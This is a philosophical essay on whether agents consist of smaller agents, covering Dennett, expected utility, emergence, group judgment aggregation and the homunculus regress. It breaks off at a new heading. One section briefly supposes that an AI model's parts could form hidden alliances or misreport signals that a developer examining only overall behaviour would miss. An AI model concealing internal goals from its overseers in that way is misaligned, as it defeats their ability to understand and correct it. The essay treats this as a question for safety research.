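# Reductionism about agency: whether agents are made of smaller agents, and what follows for AI safety

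## The claim and four ways to read it

Reductionism about agency is the view that agents consist of smaller agents, somewhat as molecules consist of atoms. An agent is roughly anything that pursues goals based on its beliefs, such as a person, a dog, a chess program or, on many accounts, a company. This reductionist view has a history in psychology and computer science, where its best-known predecessor is Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). Recently, some people have also defended it in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

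In March 2025, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI to work independently, proposed a bold version of the claim, in which agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete with one another, those subagents consist of further subagents, and so on. He thought the same patterns appeared in the drives within a person, whole people, companies, countries and civilisations, so a good theory of agency should hold at every one of these scales. In his own theory, which he calls coalitional agency and describes as tentative, subagents bind themselves to decision procedures that each has reason to follow honestly.

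A person has parts, but it doesn't follow that those parts want anything. The slogan that agents are made of agents covers at least four claims of very different strength, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

### What counts as an agent

The debate uses two definitions of an agent. The looser one comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways a player might predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, the player traces the currents through the circuits. In the design stance, the player follows the program step by step, assuming that every component does its job. In the intentional stance, the player supposes that the machine has the goal of winning and information about where the pieces stand, then works out the best move for it. Dennett thought the intentional stance was already the only practical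 one for the best chess computers of the day.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In his example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying wine. A physicist working from particles would need an enormous amount of information to make the same prediction.

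An agent, on this definition, is a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. The word "usefully" rules out objects such as a lectern. One could ascribe to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, but Dennett answers that this adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. The observer is free to take up the stance or not, but for Dennett, whether it then works is a matter of objective fact. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a condition about unity: talk of goals is justified when a goal explains varied behaviour that no single chemical explanation covers. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and the goal of getting food explains all of them.

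The stricter definition comes from economics and decision theory. An expected-utility maximiser has one set of beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and one scale of value, called a utility function. For each action *a* it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

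Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and a walker assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 8 to a walk with an umbrella whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it. If the chance of rain were below 20 per cent, the same walker would leave it at home.

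The usual case for this model rests on coherence theorems. *Why Subagents?* summarises them as showing that a system wastes resources or lets others exploit it unless it behaves as if it maximised some utility function. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the original fruit.

An expected-utility maximiser is also an agent in the looser sense, provided that an observer can work out its beliefs and utilities, but an agent in the looser sense need not be an expected-utility maximiser. Dennett's method starts by assuming perfect rationality and then revises downward for forgetfulness, error and inconsistency, so a quarrelsome company or an ambivalent person can qualify without having one scale of value. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. In the discussion that follows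 *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the field's research culture, one participant argues that expected-utility maximisation has accumulated enough anomalies to suggest that a better paradigm can be found. The essay's author replies that it works well for ideal agents, and that there may be no elegant theory of limited ones. The looser definition is the fairer test of whether an agent's parts are agents, because it does not exclude in advance everything that has internal conflicts.

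A subagent is a part of an agent that is itself an agent, and a superagent is an agent that has subagents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit applies the intentional stance at both levels. He is interested in systems where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. A corporation is one example, since it has strategies and a view of its market, and the people in it are agents too. A crowd in a shopping mall is not, because although the shoppers are agents, ascribing a goal to the crowd doesn't help predict its behavior once you know each shopper's errands. Kulveit concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group of agents a real superagent.

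### Four claims

Someone who says that agents are made of smaller agents might mean, or might have evidence for, any of these:

- The part claim: every agent has parts.
- The dependence claim: the parts of an agent and their relations fix all the facts about the agent.
- The explanation claim: the best way to explain and predict an agent goes through its parts.
- The subagent claim: every agent is made of smaller agents. In other words, every agent is a superagent.

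Denying the part claim would require believing in something like an indivisible soul. The dependence claim goes further, and philosophers call the relation it describes supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. But it is still a forgery and worth much less, because authorship and price also depend on history and buyers.

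Agents raise the same difficulty. According to Dennett, a state of a thermostat is a belief about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water level if it were attached to a tank instead. The dependence claim is therefore plausible only if its "relations" include relations to the surroundings as well as those among the parts.

### A thermostat, a person and a company

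An old-fashioned thermostat has a switch, some wire and a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. These parts, their arrangement and their connection to the boiler determine everything about it. They also give an engineer the best explanation of it, because the bending of the strip accounts for every time the boiler goes on or off. So the part claim, the dependence claim and the explanation claim all hold. The subagent claim fails because attributing a desire to bend to the strip doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, just as attributing desires to the lectern doesn't help.

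A defender can reply that a thermostat is not an agent, and Dennett himself treats it as about the most degenerate case worth discussing. But any standard that excludes the thermostat also applies to the parts of everything else. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a page of personal notes, reports second-hand that Ngo would require a subagent to have situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. The thermostat is not a counterexample by that standard, but it is far from clear how many of the proposed parts of a human mind would meet it.

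The same notes describe a graded view, which they attribute to the biologist Michael Levin. On this view, there is no sharp line between agents and other things, and a system with a given degree of agency consists of parts with slightly less. The thermostat is not a problem for this view, but anyone who holds it has given up the claim that the parts are agents in the same sense as the whole.

The claims are harder to judge for a person. The part claim holds, and so does the dependence claim, unless consciousness is something over and above the brain, which philosophers still dispute. Whether the explanation claim holds depends on the question being asked. The best guide to when Mrs Gardner's caller will arrive is what he has promised and what he wants. If he has a stroke, the best guide to how he will speak afterwards is which part of his brain lost its blood supply.

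Feeling torn between desires does not show that a person contains subagents. Someone who wants both to finish a piece of work and to go to bed can seem to contain two parties, and Kulveit finds it natural to think about minds this way. He describes people who suppress many of their own motivations as living under something like an internal dictatorship, and says he aims for cooperation among his own desires. But a desire alone is not an agent. To count as one, the wish to go to bed would have to pass a demanding test. It would need beliefs as well as a goal, and treating it as a separate party would have to predict the person's behavior better than ascribing two conflicting desires to one person.

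The company is the best case for the subagent claim, because its employees are clearly agents. Whether the company itself is an agent is an open question, and Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, describes the question of which groups qualify as still contested. If a company qualifies, it is a superagent. Its parts also include contracts, machines and bank balances, so "made of smaller agents" can only mean that some of the parts are agents. The dependence claim holds if company law and customers count among the relations. Whether the explanation claim holds again depends on the question. A rival can predict that an airline will match a fare cut without knowing who sets its fares, but a journalist who wants to know why the airline bought the wrong aircraft needs to know who made the decision.

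### What follows from what

The subagent claim entails the part claim, since a subagent is by definition a part. The thermostat shows that the part claim does not entail the subagent claim.

The subagent claim does not entail the explanation claim. A thought experiment that Dennett takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick shows why. Martians can predict the closing figures of the stock exchange days ahead by calculating the paths of particles, without thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. Dennett holds that they would still miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, indefinitely many other finger or vocal cord movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The pattern that matters is the order, and calculating particle paths does not identify it.

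The Martian example shows that dependence differs from explanation, because the particles fix every fact and yet the most illuminating explanation leaves them out. The same is true when the parts are people. Suppose any of a firm's twenty brokers would have placed the order on the firm's instructions. The broker who did place it is an agent and a part of the firm, but facts about that broker add nothing to an explanation of the firm's behaviour.

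The explanation claim also doesn't entail the subagent claim. The design stance explains a chess computer through its parts, which Dennett notes can be described at several levels, as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. Each part has a task, but the explanation works without giving any of them a goal or a belief. Much of ordinary engineering consists of explanations like this.

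Finally, the dependence claim allows a whole to have goals that none of its parts has. If a thermostat has any goals, keeping the room at 20 degrees is one of them, but none of its components has that goal. Still, two thermostats with identical components, arranged and connected in the same way, cannot have different target temperatures. Emergent agency is a goal, or goal-directed behaviour, that belongs to the whole and to none of its parts. It is also compatible with the subagent claim, since the parts may be agents with other goals. But it means that listing the goals of the parts is not enough to find the goals of the whole.

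### Weak and strong emergence

Writers use the word "emergence" for two different things. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers remarked that the papers for a workshop on the subject were about evenly divided between the two, and he saw an obvious danger of people talking past one another.

In weak emergence, the whole follows from the parts, but one can work it out only by running or simulating them. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* (Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes) describes this in terms of inference, where the prediction has to reproduce every intermediate step. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules about their neighbours. The rules determine what any starting pattern will become, but no general formula gives its state after a thousand steps, so one computes the steps.

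Strong emergence is far more radical. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. The idea goes back to the British philosopher C. D. Broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he required that the properties of the whole not be deducible even from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. In 1925 he gave the example of table salt, whose properties he thought nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine separately and in their other compounds. Quantum mechanics has since weakened the example by allowing chemists to calculate a great deal about salt from its atoms.

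Weak emergence is compatible with the dependence claim. If running the parts produces the behaviour of the whole, then the same parts in the same arrangement and surroundings produce the same behaviour (or the same probabilities, where chance plays a role), so the whole cannot differ unless something at the lower level does. Strong emergence contradicts the claim because it allows the whole to differ even if the parts and their relations are exactly the same. Wilson (2024) draws a similar line in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*: if the parts are physical, weak emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical, and strong emergence is not.

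Failure of deduction is an unreliable sign of strong emergence. *Emergence's Collapse Problem* reports Wilson's objection that such failures are not distinctive of strong emergence. The dependence claim concerns whether the parts fix the whole, and they might do so even if nobody could derive the whole from them.

The other qualification concerns the word "fix". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on supervenience, several philosophers read Broad as saying that emergent properties do supervene on the parts, but only by a law of nature. There would then be laws that attach certain properties to certain wholes, in addition to the laws that govern the parts. If the dependence claim allows these extra laws to help fix the properties of the whole, even Broad can accept it, and so can a believer in immaterial minds. The claim is substantive only if it requires the parts, their relations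 and the laws that govern the parts to be sufficient by themselves, and on that reading strong emergence contradicts it.

Murialdo and colleagues note that Chalmers regards consciousness as a clear instance of strong emergence. If he is right, the dependence claim is false of people, but it would not follow that their agency is strongly emergent. A philosophical zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no experience, would answer the telephone and bring home the wine just as the person would. An observer would predict its behavior equally well by ascribing goals and beliefs to it, so it would be an agent by the definition above. Someone who argues that agency appears only at the level of the whole can therefore make the case with weak emergence alone, without denying the dependence claim.

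### What a safety argument needs

Kulveit sketches how this could matter for AI. In training, a model learns about different goals, such as being helpful to the user and being harmless. It can then be pictured as made up of smaller AIs that keep track of different things, interact, and change the whole over time. If this picture is accurate, the theory of bargaining and conflict applies inside the model, and a developer who examined only its overall behaviour could miss an alliance among its parts, or one part suppressing another.

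That argument needs the subagent claim, at least for models of the relevant kind. The fact that a model has layers and billions of adjustable numbers supports only the part claim. The fact that those numbers and the input determine what the model will do supports the dependence claim, and tracing an answer to a particular component supports the explanation claim for that answer. None of this shows that the component has goals of its own, which it would need in order to bargain.

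## What groups show about how agents are made

Anyone can watch the members of a court or a company at work and ask them what they want. Nobody can do the same with the supposed members of a single mind. So people who think that every agent consists of smaller agents often argue from groups, where the parts are in plain view, to individuals, where they are not. The argument has four steps:

1. Some groups are agents.
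2. The parts of those groups are agents as well.
3. Single agents, such as people, resemble groups in the relevant respects.
4. So single agents also consist of agents, and studying groups tells us how they work.

The claims about groups hold up fairly well. The resemblance is only partial, and the conclusion would not follow even if it were closer.

### What makes a group an agent

Philip Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) begins with what any agent needs. Pettit thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent because it turns to follow the sun, since it responds to only one simple kind of change. He does count a robot that stands fallen bottles upright. The robot scans the table, registers the size, shape and position of each object, and adjusts its movements to suit. Pettit uses the term "purposive flexibility" for this ability to pursue a goal across varied circumstances,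 guided by representations of them.

For Pettit, people can share a goal and achieve it jointly without being a group agent. Suppose some people on a beach see a child drowning, realise that none of them can reach the child alone, and form a human chain into the water. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done with a life raft, or on a hike with the child stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what those particular people would have come up with. A corporation, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and the procedures outlast changes of staff. Pettit describes this as having a plan for making plans. It is a better test than Kulveit had for distinguishing a superagent from a crowd of shoppers.

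Pettit's other conditions concern how human beings bring this about. The members must go along with the roles that the organisation assigns to them and to others. They must do so intentionally, meaning that they know they are contributing, but not necessarily voluntarily. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still counts. The group also needs a voice to guide its members, which can be that of an authorised spokesperson or one that the members construct through a procedure. Once it has a voice, the group can make commitments and honour them.

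Forming a consistent group view is difficult because a group that simply reports what most of its members think can contradict itself.

### Why a consistent group must overrule its members

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant breached it (*q*).

| | Valid contract (*p*) | Breach (*q*) | Liable (*p* and *q*) |
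|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*". The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces similar structures back to Poisson in 1837. Pettit named the general version, which doesn't depend on legal doctrine, the discursive dilemma. It has the same form as Condorcet's paradox, a better-known puzzle about voting in which majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

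Any consistent and complete set of answers the court gives will contradict the majority on at least one of the three questions. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, it finds the defendant liable, though two of the three judges disagree. If it clears the defendant, it must deny that there was a contract or that there was a breach, and a majority accepts each of those claims.

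The conflict can be more extreme, with a group adopting a policy that every member opposes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their firm and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if three premises hold: the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so if the firm votes on the premises and follows the results, it will buy the guard.

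List and Pettit proved that majority voting is only one instance of the problem. Take a group of at least two people and a set of propositions that includes *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and "not (*p* and *q*)". Assume that each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person accepts every proposition in the set that follows from what he or she already accepts). A procedure takes in everybody's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit ask it to meet three conditions:

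- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and closed individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

Their theorem is that no procedure that meets all three conditions always returns judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

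The table contains the proof for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with equally many supporters get the same verdict. In the table, *p*, *q* and "not (*p* and *q*)" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "*p* and *q*", but that implies *p*, which it has rejected.

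For a larger odd number, add people in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still holds. For an even number, let half the group accept "*p* and *q*" and the other half reject it. The proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. Since the proof doesn't depend on a threshold of one half, requiring two-thirds or unanimity doesn't avoid the problem.

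According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that the impossibility result still holds if anonymity is weakened to the requirement that nobody be a dictator. The encyclopedia also reports that majority voting can produce inconsistent group judgments exactly when the agenda contains three or more propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed.

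Real groups get by because they give something up. List and Pettit describe several ways of doing so:

- The members' opinions may converge on a pattern in which everyone can stand in a line from left to right, so that on each question all the supporters are on one side. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle about everything, and the group is as consistent as that person. This breaches universal domain, since the method works only while the members happen to hold such opinions.
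- One person, such as a director, may have the authority to settle the group's view. This breaches anonymity.
- The group may vote only on certain prior questions and deduce the rest, as the court does when it votes on the premises. This breaches systematicity.
- The group may leave some questions unanswered, which gives up completeness.

A group that acts over months or years faces the dilemma even if it never votes on several linked questions at once. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that resolves in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, when it considers whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes constrain the answer, whatever most members now prefer. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that every group that avows purposes will run into the dilemma and has to resolve it by imposing reason on the collective.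 He concludes that such groups are subjects with intentions of their own.

Other philosophers think that group agents are fictions. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes those who take talk of group minds as metaphor, those who think the agency belongs to particular individuals, and those who think social theory can do without group agency. The second view is right about some cases. If a firm's opinions are always its director's, ascribing them to the firm adds little. But in the pay example, no individual holds the firm's set of opinions, and an observer who asked the workers about the sacrifice would predict the wrong decision.

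The strongest reply is that an observer who knew the procedure and asked the members about the three premises would correctly predict the firm's decision without mentioning the firm's mind. That is true, as we should expect if a group's attitudes supervene on its members and their relations. But customers and rivals rarely know how each member votes. They predict what the firm will do by assuming it will act consistently with what it has announced and done. Because those predictions work, some groups are agents in the looser sense.

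### Are the members still agents?

The philosopher Carol Rovane denies that judges and workers are automatically agents of human size.

In her view, an agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that stand in the right relations. A commitment to rational unity binds them together, which means resolving conflicts among beliefs, accepting what follows from them, ranking options consistently, and acting on a judgment of what would be best, all things considered. Having one body and one brain doesn't guarantee this unity. A human being starts life moved by the desires of the moment, and achieving unity takes effort. People make that effort for the sake of projects that need it, and the projects determine how far the unity extends. A career may require it across most of one person's life, but other projects may require it across several people's lives or within only part of one life.

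Her example is a philosophy department designing a doctoral curriculum. If the professors just argued and voted, the only explanation they could give a student for a requirement would be that the vote went that way. So they pool all their relevant considerations and work out what these support together. The department then has its own reasons for its requirements. According to Rovane, the thinking that a professor does for this purpose belongs to the department's point of view, and the rest of the professor's thinking can form another agent, somewhat smaller than a human being.

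If she is right, the department and the reduced professors are separate agents with the thoughts divided among them, so the department does not contain the professors as smaller agents.

But Rovane's standard for agency is stricter than the predictive one. A colleague can predict what a professor will do at the curriculum meeting, and at home afterwards, by ascribing one body of beliefs and goals to her, perhaps allowing for her role. As long as this works, she is an agent by the predictive standard, as well as a part of the department. Rovane's description fits better when a role governs what someone does, as with an official who spends the day drafting a policy that she will vote against at the next election. Even then, an observer can usually explain both the drafting and the vote by saying that she wants to keep her job and dislikes the policy. So the members of groups are agents, but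 this is an observation about particular people, and it could be less true in an institution that absorbed its members enough.

### How far a single mind resembles a group

Kulveit thinks that states and multicellular organisms are nested in the same way as corporations. He compares our understanding of nested agents to the understanding of conflict and cooperation before game theory. People who wrote about warfare, gambling and board games each understood part of the subject, but few would have guessed that the same mathematics applied to all three. He hopes for a similar breakthrough with nested agents.

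He requires such a theory to treat the whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object, so a theory that represents employees as agents but their company as a contract would not qualify. It should also allow different levels to have different beliefs, and one level to have goals about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Eventually he would like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

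Ngo wants a scale-free theory, one in which the same description applies at every level, so he prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". A theory that describes three layers doing three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free. Coalitions divide into smaller coalitions, as a country divides into provinces and a party into factions.

List and Pettit's theorem shows that the single-type requirement is demanding. If the type is "a complete, consistent and closed set of judgments", then every judge's judgments in the table belong to it, but the majority's do not. Combining objects of one type by an even-handed rule can therefore produce something of another type. A whole needs suitable members or a special procedure to be of the same type as its parts, and a theory of nested agents has to explain where these come from.

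A toy model proposed in response to Kulveit illustrates the requirement. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. In the model, a choice has a purpose if there are some beliefs and utilities for which it would be the single best option. Tossing the coin can be the best option for a player who believes that the other will anticipate and exploit any definite choice, so if both players toss, each has a purpose. But the pair has no outside opponent who could exploit a definite choice. For the pair, the expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of heads and tails, so some definite choice is always at least as good. By the same definition, then, the two players are agents but the pair is not a superagent.

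In this model, the pair can't have a purpose unless each player has one too. If a joint choice is the single best one for the pair, then each player's share of it is the single best one given what the other does. This is only weak support for the subagent claim, because by this standard any component that could have been in another state has a purpose, including the switch in a thermostat.

Kulveit's own candidate for a common type comes from active inference, a theory that grew out of neuroscience and is associated with Karl Friston. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he tells Filan that the theory describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it true. Someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking up the cup. The theory treats goals as predictions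 that never update. If a person's body temperature drops, they warm up rather than come to expect a lower temperature. Beliefs and goals are then both predictions, and the same equations could in principle describe a person and a company.

Filan objects that beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, while desires are supposed to change the world. An agent that aimed only to reduce the error in its prediction of seeing a cup could just look at a nearby picture of one. Kulveit thinks the mathematics can handle the difference. But he says the claim about action is more controversial among neuroscientists than the claim about perception, and he compares the state of the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Even if the equations of a finished theory described both a firm and a person, that would show that both are agents, but not whether the person has parts that the equations also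 describe.

Rovane offers the most direct argument that groups and individual people are alike as agents. She holds that rational unity is the same thing wherever it occurs. A department has to talk to think, whereas a person can think silently, but both are trying to work out what a body of considerations supports. She also thinks that a single human life can contain several agents, if different projects unify different parts of it.

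This helps the subagent claim less than it appears to. Rovane calls her view reductionism about agency, but she reduces agents to thoughts and actions, not to smaller agents. On her view, a person who has achieved unity across a whole life is one agent with no smaller agents inside. One body can contain multiple agents, but anyone who believes that it does in a given case has to find the separate projects and the separate efforts at unity.

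### What employees can do that parts of a mind may not

We are confident that companies have agents as parts mainly because most people in a company had goals before they joined and will keep them when they leave. We can observe an employee at home, in another job or in dispute with the firm, and attributing goals and beliefs to them still works. We lack this kind of evidence for minds, because nobody can take a desire out of a person and see what it pursues by itself.

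Members can also lie to get the outcome they want. Suppose the court in the table votes on the premises, and Judge B, who thinks that there was a contract but no breach, cares only about clearing the defendant. If B votes honestly, the court finds the defendant liable. If B falsely denies that there was a contract, that premise fails by two votes to one and the defendant is cleared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure that can remove this incentive to lie, in which voters grade each option and the group adopts the median grade. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating if they care only about getting a collective grade close to their own. The incentive can return if the group uses the grades to choose a winner.

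The procedures for encouraging honesty in Ngo's theory matter in a parliament or a firm, where members have private aims and can misreport them. They would matter in a mind only if its parts also had private aims and could misreport them, rather than just passing on signals.

Insects complicate this contrast. Pettit thinks of ants and bees as agents in their own right, and he compares a colony to a single organism. But he describes each insect's work for the colony as more or less mechanical, with no individual discretion, like the work of cells in a body. So agents can compose a larger agent without being free to refuse, and a defender of subagents could say that a mind is more like a hive than a firm. That position is reasonable, but it gives up most of what made groups instructive, because contracts, resignations and strategic votes would have no counterpart in the mind.

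A group's size and speed of communication also affect which values its members can share. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to share complex values. Members who can't work out what they all care about fall back on an aim that each can expect the others to choose, and the simplest such aim is to keep the organisation going. The notes cite as examples communist states that turned to nationalism and AI safety laboratories that turned to building more capable AI. They contrast these with Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm that lasted almost 1,500 years and was a small family business for most of that time.

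The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The examples are few and hand-picked. Organisations that don't try to survive also tend to disappear, so a survey of existing ones would find an interest in survival whether or not communication caused it. If the conjecture is right, it weakens the inference from groups to minds. The parts of one brain or computer program exchange information far faster than the employees of a multinational, so we shouldn't expect them to share a tendency that comes from slow communication among people.

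A related objection applies to any theory that treats every scale alike. The parts of a group should cooperate to about the extent that selection acts on the group as a whole. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because they live or die together, whereas the employees of a bankrupt firm find other jobs, so their interests can diverge from the firm's. The same reasoning applies to time, since a company can make ten-year investments if no rival could drive it out of business within ten years. Predicting how united an agent will be therefore requires knowing what selected it and over what period, and a description that is the same at all scales leaves this out.

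The objection is limited because selection doesn't explain how millions of unrelated people build a country and start a space programme. To explain that, the objection relies on a further claim that agents beyond a certain level of intelligence extend their values well past the circumstances that produced them. Still, the objection shows that two systems with the same nested structure can behave very differently. Cells in a body and workers in a firm are both parts of a larger whole, but we would greatly overestimate the conflict among the cells if we judged it by our experience of the workers.

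### What carries over from groups to single agents

Even if single agents closely resembled groups, it would not follow that they are made of agents. The bottle-righting robot has the purposive flexibility that Pettit requires of a corporation, and its parts are receptors, wheels and levers. He also regards the cells of an organism as non-agents that together make up an agent. Kulveit and others who see agency in cells would dispute that example, but the robot is enough to show that an agent can be made of non-agents. A corporation's flexibility depends on how it takes in information, settles on a plan and gets its parts to carry it out. Both people and devices without desires can fill those roles.

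Groups show that an agent can be made of smaller agents that remain agents while part of it. They also indicate what evidence for subagents in a mind would look like. A part would be a good candidate if it kept pursuing a goal in settings where the rest of the system did not, or if it misreported what it had detected when an accurate report would lead the whole system to act against that goal.

The discursive dilemma carries over most easily, because it doesn't depend on the voters being agents. Suppose a chemical plant has three monitoring programs, each of which reports whether a tank is full, whether its inlet valve is open, and whether it is about to overflow. The tank will overflow if and only if it is full and the valve is open. The programs' reports can conflict in the same way as the judges' opinions did. A controller that follows the majority on every question will then record that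 the tank is full, that the valve is open and that the tank is not about to overflow. To avoid this, the engineers have to build in a rule that sometimes overrides the majority. Predicting the controller then requires knowing that rule as well as the reports, even though the programs have no goals and nothing to bargain over.

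## Whether the parts of an agent must be agents

Pettit's bottle-righting robot is an agent, yet its wheels and levers don't seem to want anything. Someone who holds that every agent consists of smaller agents can reply that the wheels and levers are very simple agents too. But then the parts of a lever must also be agents, and so must the parts of those parts.

### The regress

If every agent has a smaller agent among its parts, the division never ends. But a person has a finite number of atoms, so it has to end somewhere. The argument has three steps:

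1. Among all the physical agents that exist, pick one with the fewest atoms.
2. If the subagent claim is true, this agent has a smaller agent as a part, and that part has fewer atoms.
3. This contradicts the choice in step 1, so the subagent claim is false.

At least one agent, then, has no agents among its parts. This remains true if we divide its atoms into smaller parts, because ascribing goals to an electron is as useless for prediction as ascribing them to a lectern.

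A defender could object that parts need not be smaller pieces of matter. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of a Python program. It runs on an interpreter written in C, which runs on machine code, and all three use the same processor. Two drives in a brain might likewise use the same neurons. But the argument also works if we count information instead of atoms. A finite physical system can store only finitely many bits, and anything that does just part of its processing needs fewer bits.

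*Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, a blog post that retells another researcher's ideas from memory, accepts the exception and builds on it. The lowest level consists of tools, such as bones and hammers, which serve a purpose but have no goals. Simple agents, such as bacteria and thermostats, have one fixed goal and consist of tools and sometimes other simple agents. Complex agents, such as foxes and corporations, trade off several goals. The post acknowledges that it can't explain how the goals of simple agents add up to those of a complex one, such as how a person made partly of white blood cells comes to want to read a good book.

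The strict subagent claim is therefore false. A similar claim can be true only if "agent" has a weaker meaning for the parts than for the whole, and its defenders have used several such meanings.

### Parts that get simpler until they are mindless

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky calls the parts of a mind agents, but he means simple processes that are themselves mindless, and the mind comes from how they interact. Most of them would not be agents by the predictive standard, so the book does not defend the subagent claim.

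Dennett gave the best-known version of this answer in *Brainstorms* (1978), in response to an old problem about homunculi, or little people in the head. If we explain sight by supposing that an inner viewer watches a picture, we then have to explain how the inner viewer sees. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes his solution. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English first divides the job among evaluators, rememberers and overseers, which are homunculi with purposes and some information. The programmer then divides each into less clever homunculi, until the only ones left have jobs such as picking the larger of two numbers. A machine can do those jobs, so there is no homunculus left to explain.

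Dennett's solution keeps agents at the upper levels but gives up the claim that every agent has agents as parts. It also requires parts to be less clever than the whole, which is more than is needed to stop the regress. The employees of a firm are often cleverer than the firm, and the regress still stops if dividing them further eventually reaches mindless parts.

Thirty years later, Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still thought this basically right but said he had stopped the division at least one step too early. A computer supplies power to all its circuits, so none of them risks going without. He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. He called neurons highly competent agents, though not conscious in any rich sense. In a 2017 book that Gessell and De Brigard also quote,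 he put the mindless level inside the neuron, among its motor proteins and microtubules.

The evidence that neurons have goals is weaker than the evidence that they are complicated. Gessell and De Brigard cite findings that neurons pass signals through direct links as well as synapses, release chemicals that affect whole circuits, and may carry signals about several stimuli at once. These findings rule out modeling the neuron as a simple switch, but a more elaborate mechanical model might explain them just as well as one that gives the neuron goals.

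Even if neurons are agents, they may not be the agents that the subagent claim needs. Gessell and De Brigard point out that dividing a mind from the top down and building it up from neurons may produce different parts. A psychologist might divide memory into encoders and retrievers, while a neuroscientist might find a network that predicts whether some property is present, one that the psychologist's account of memory doesn't include. The same mismatch affects the subagent claim. A neuron that competes for energy has no preference between finishing work and going to bed, so a population of selfish neurons would not give a person torn between the two a pair of factions that could bargain.

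### Agency in degrees

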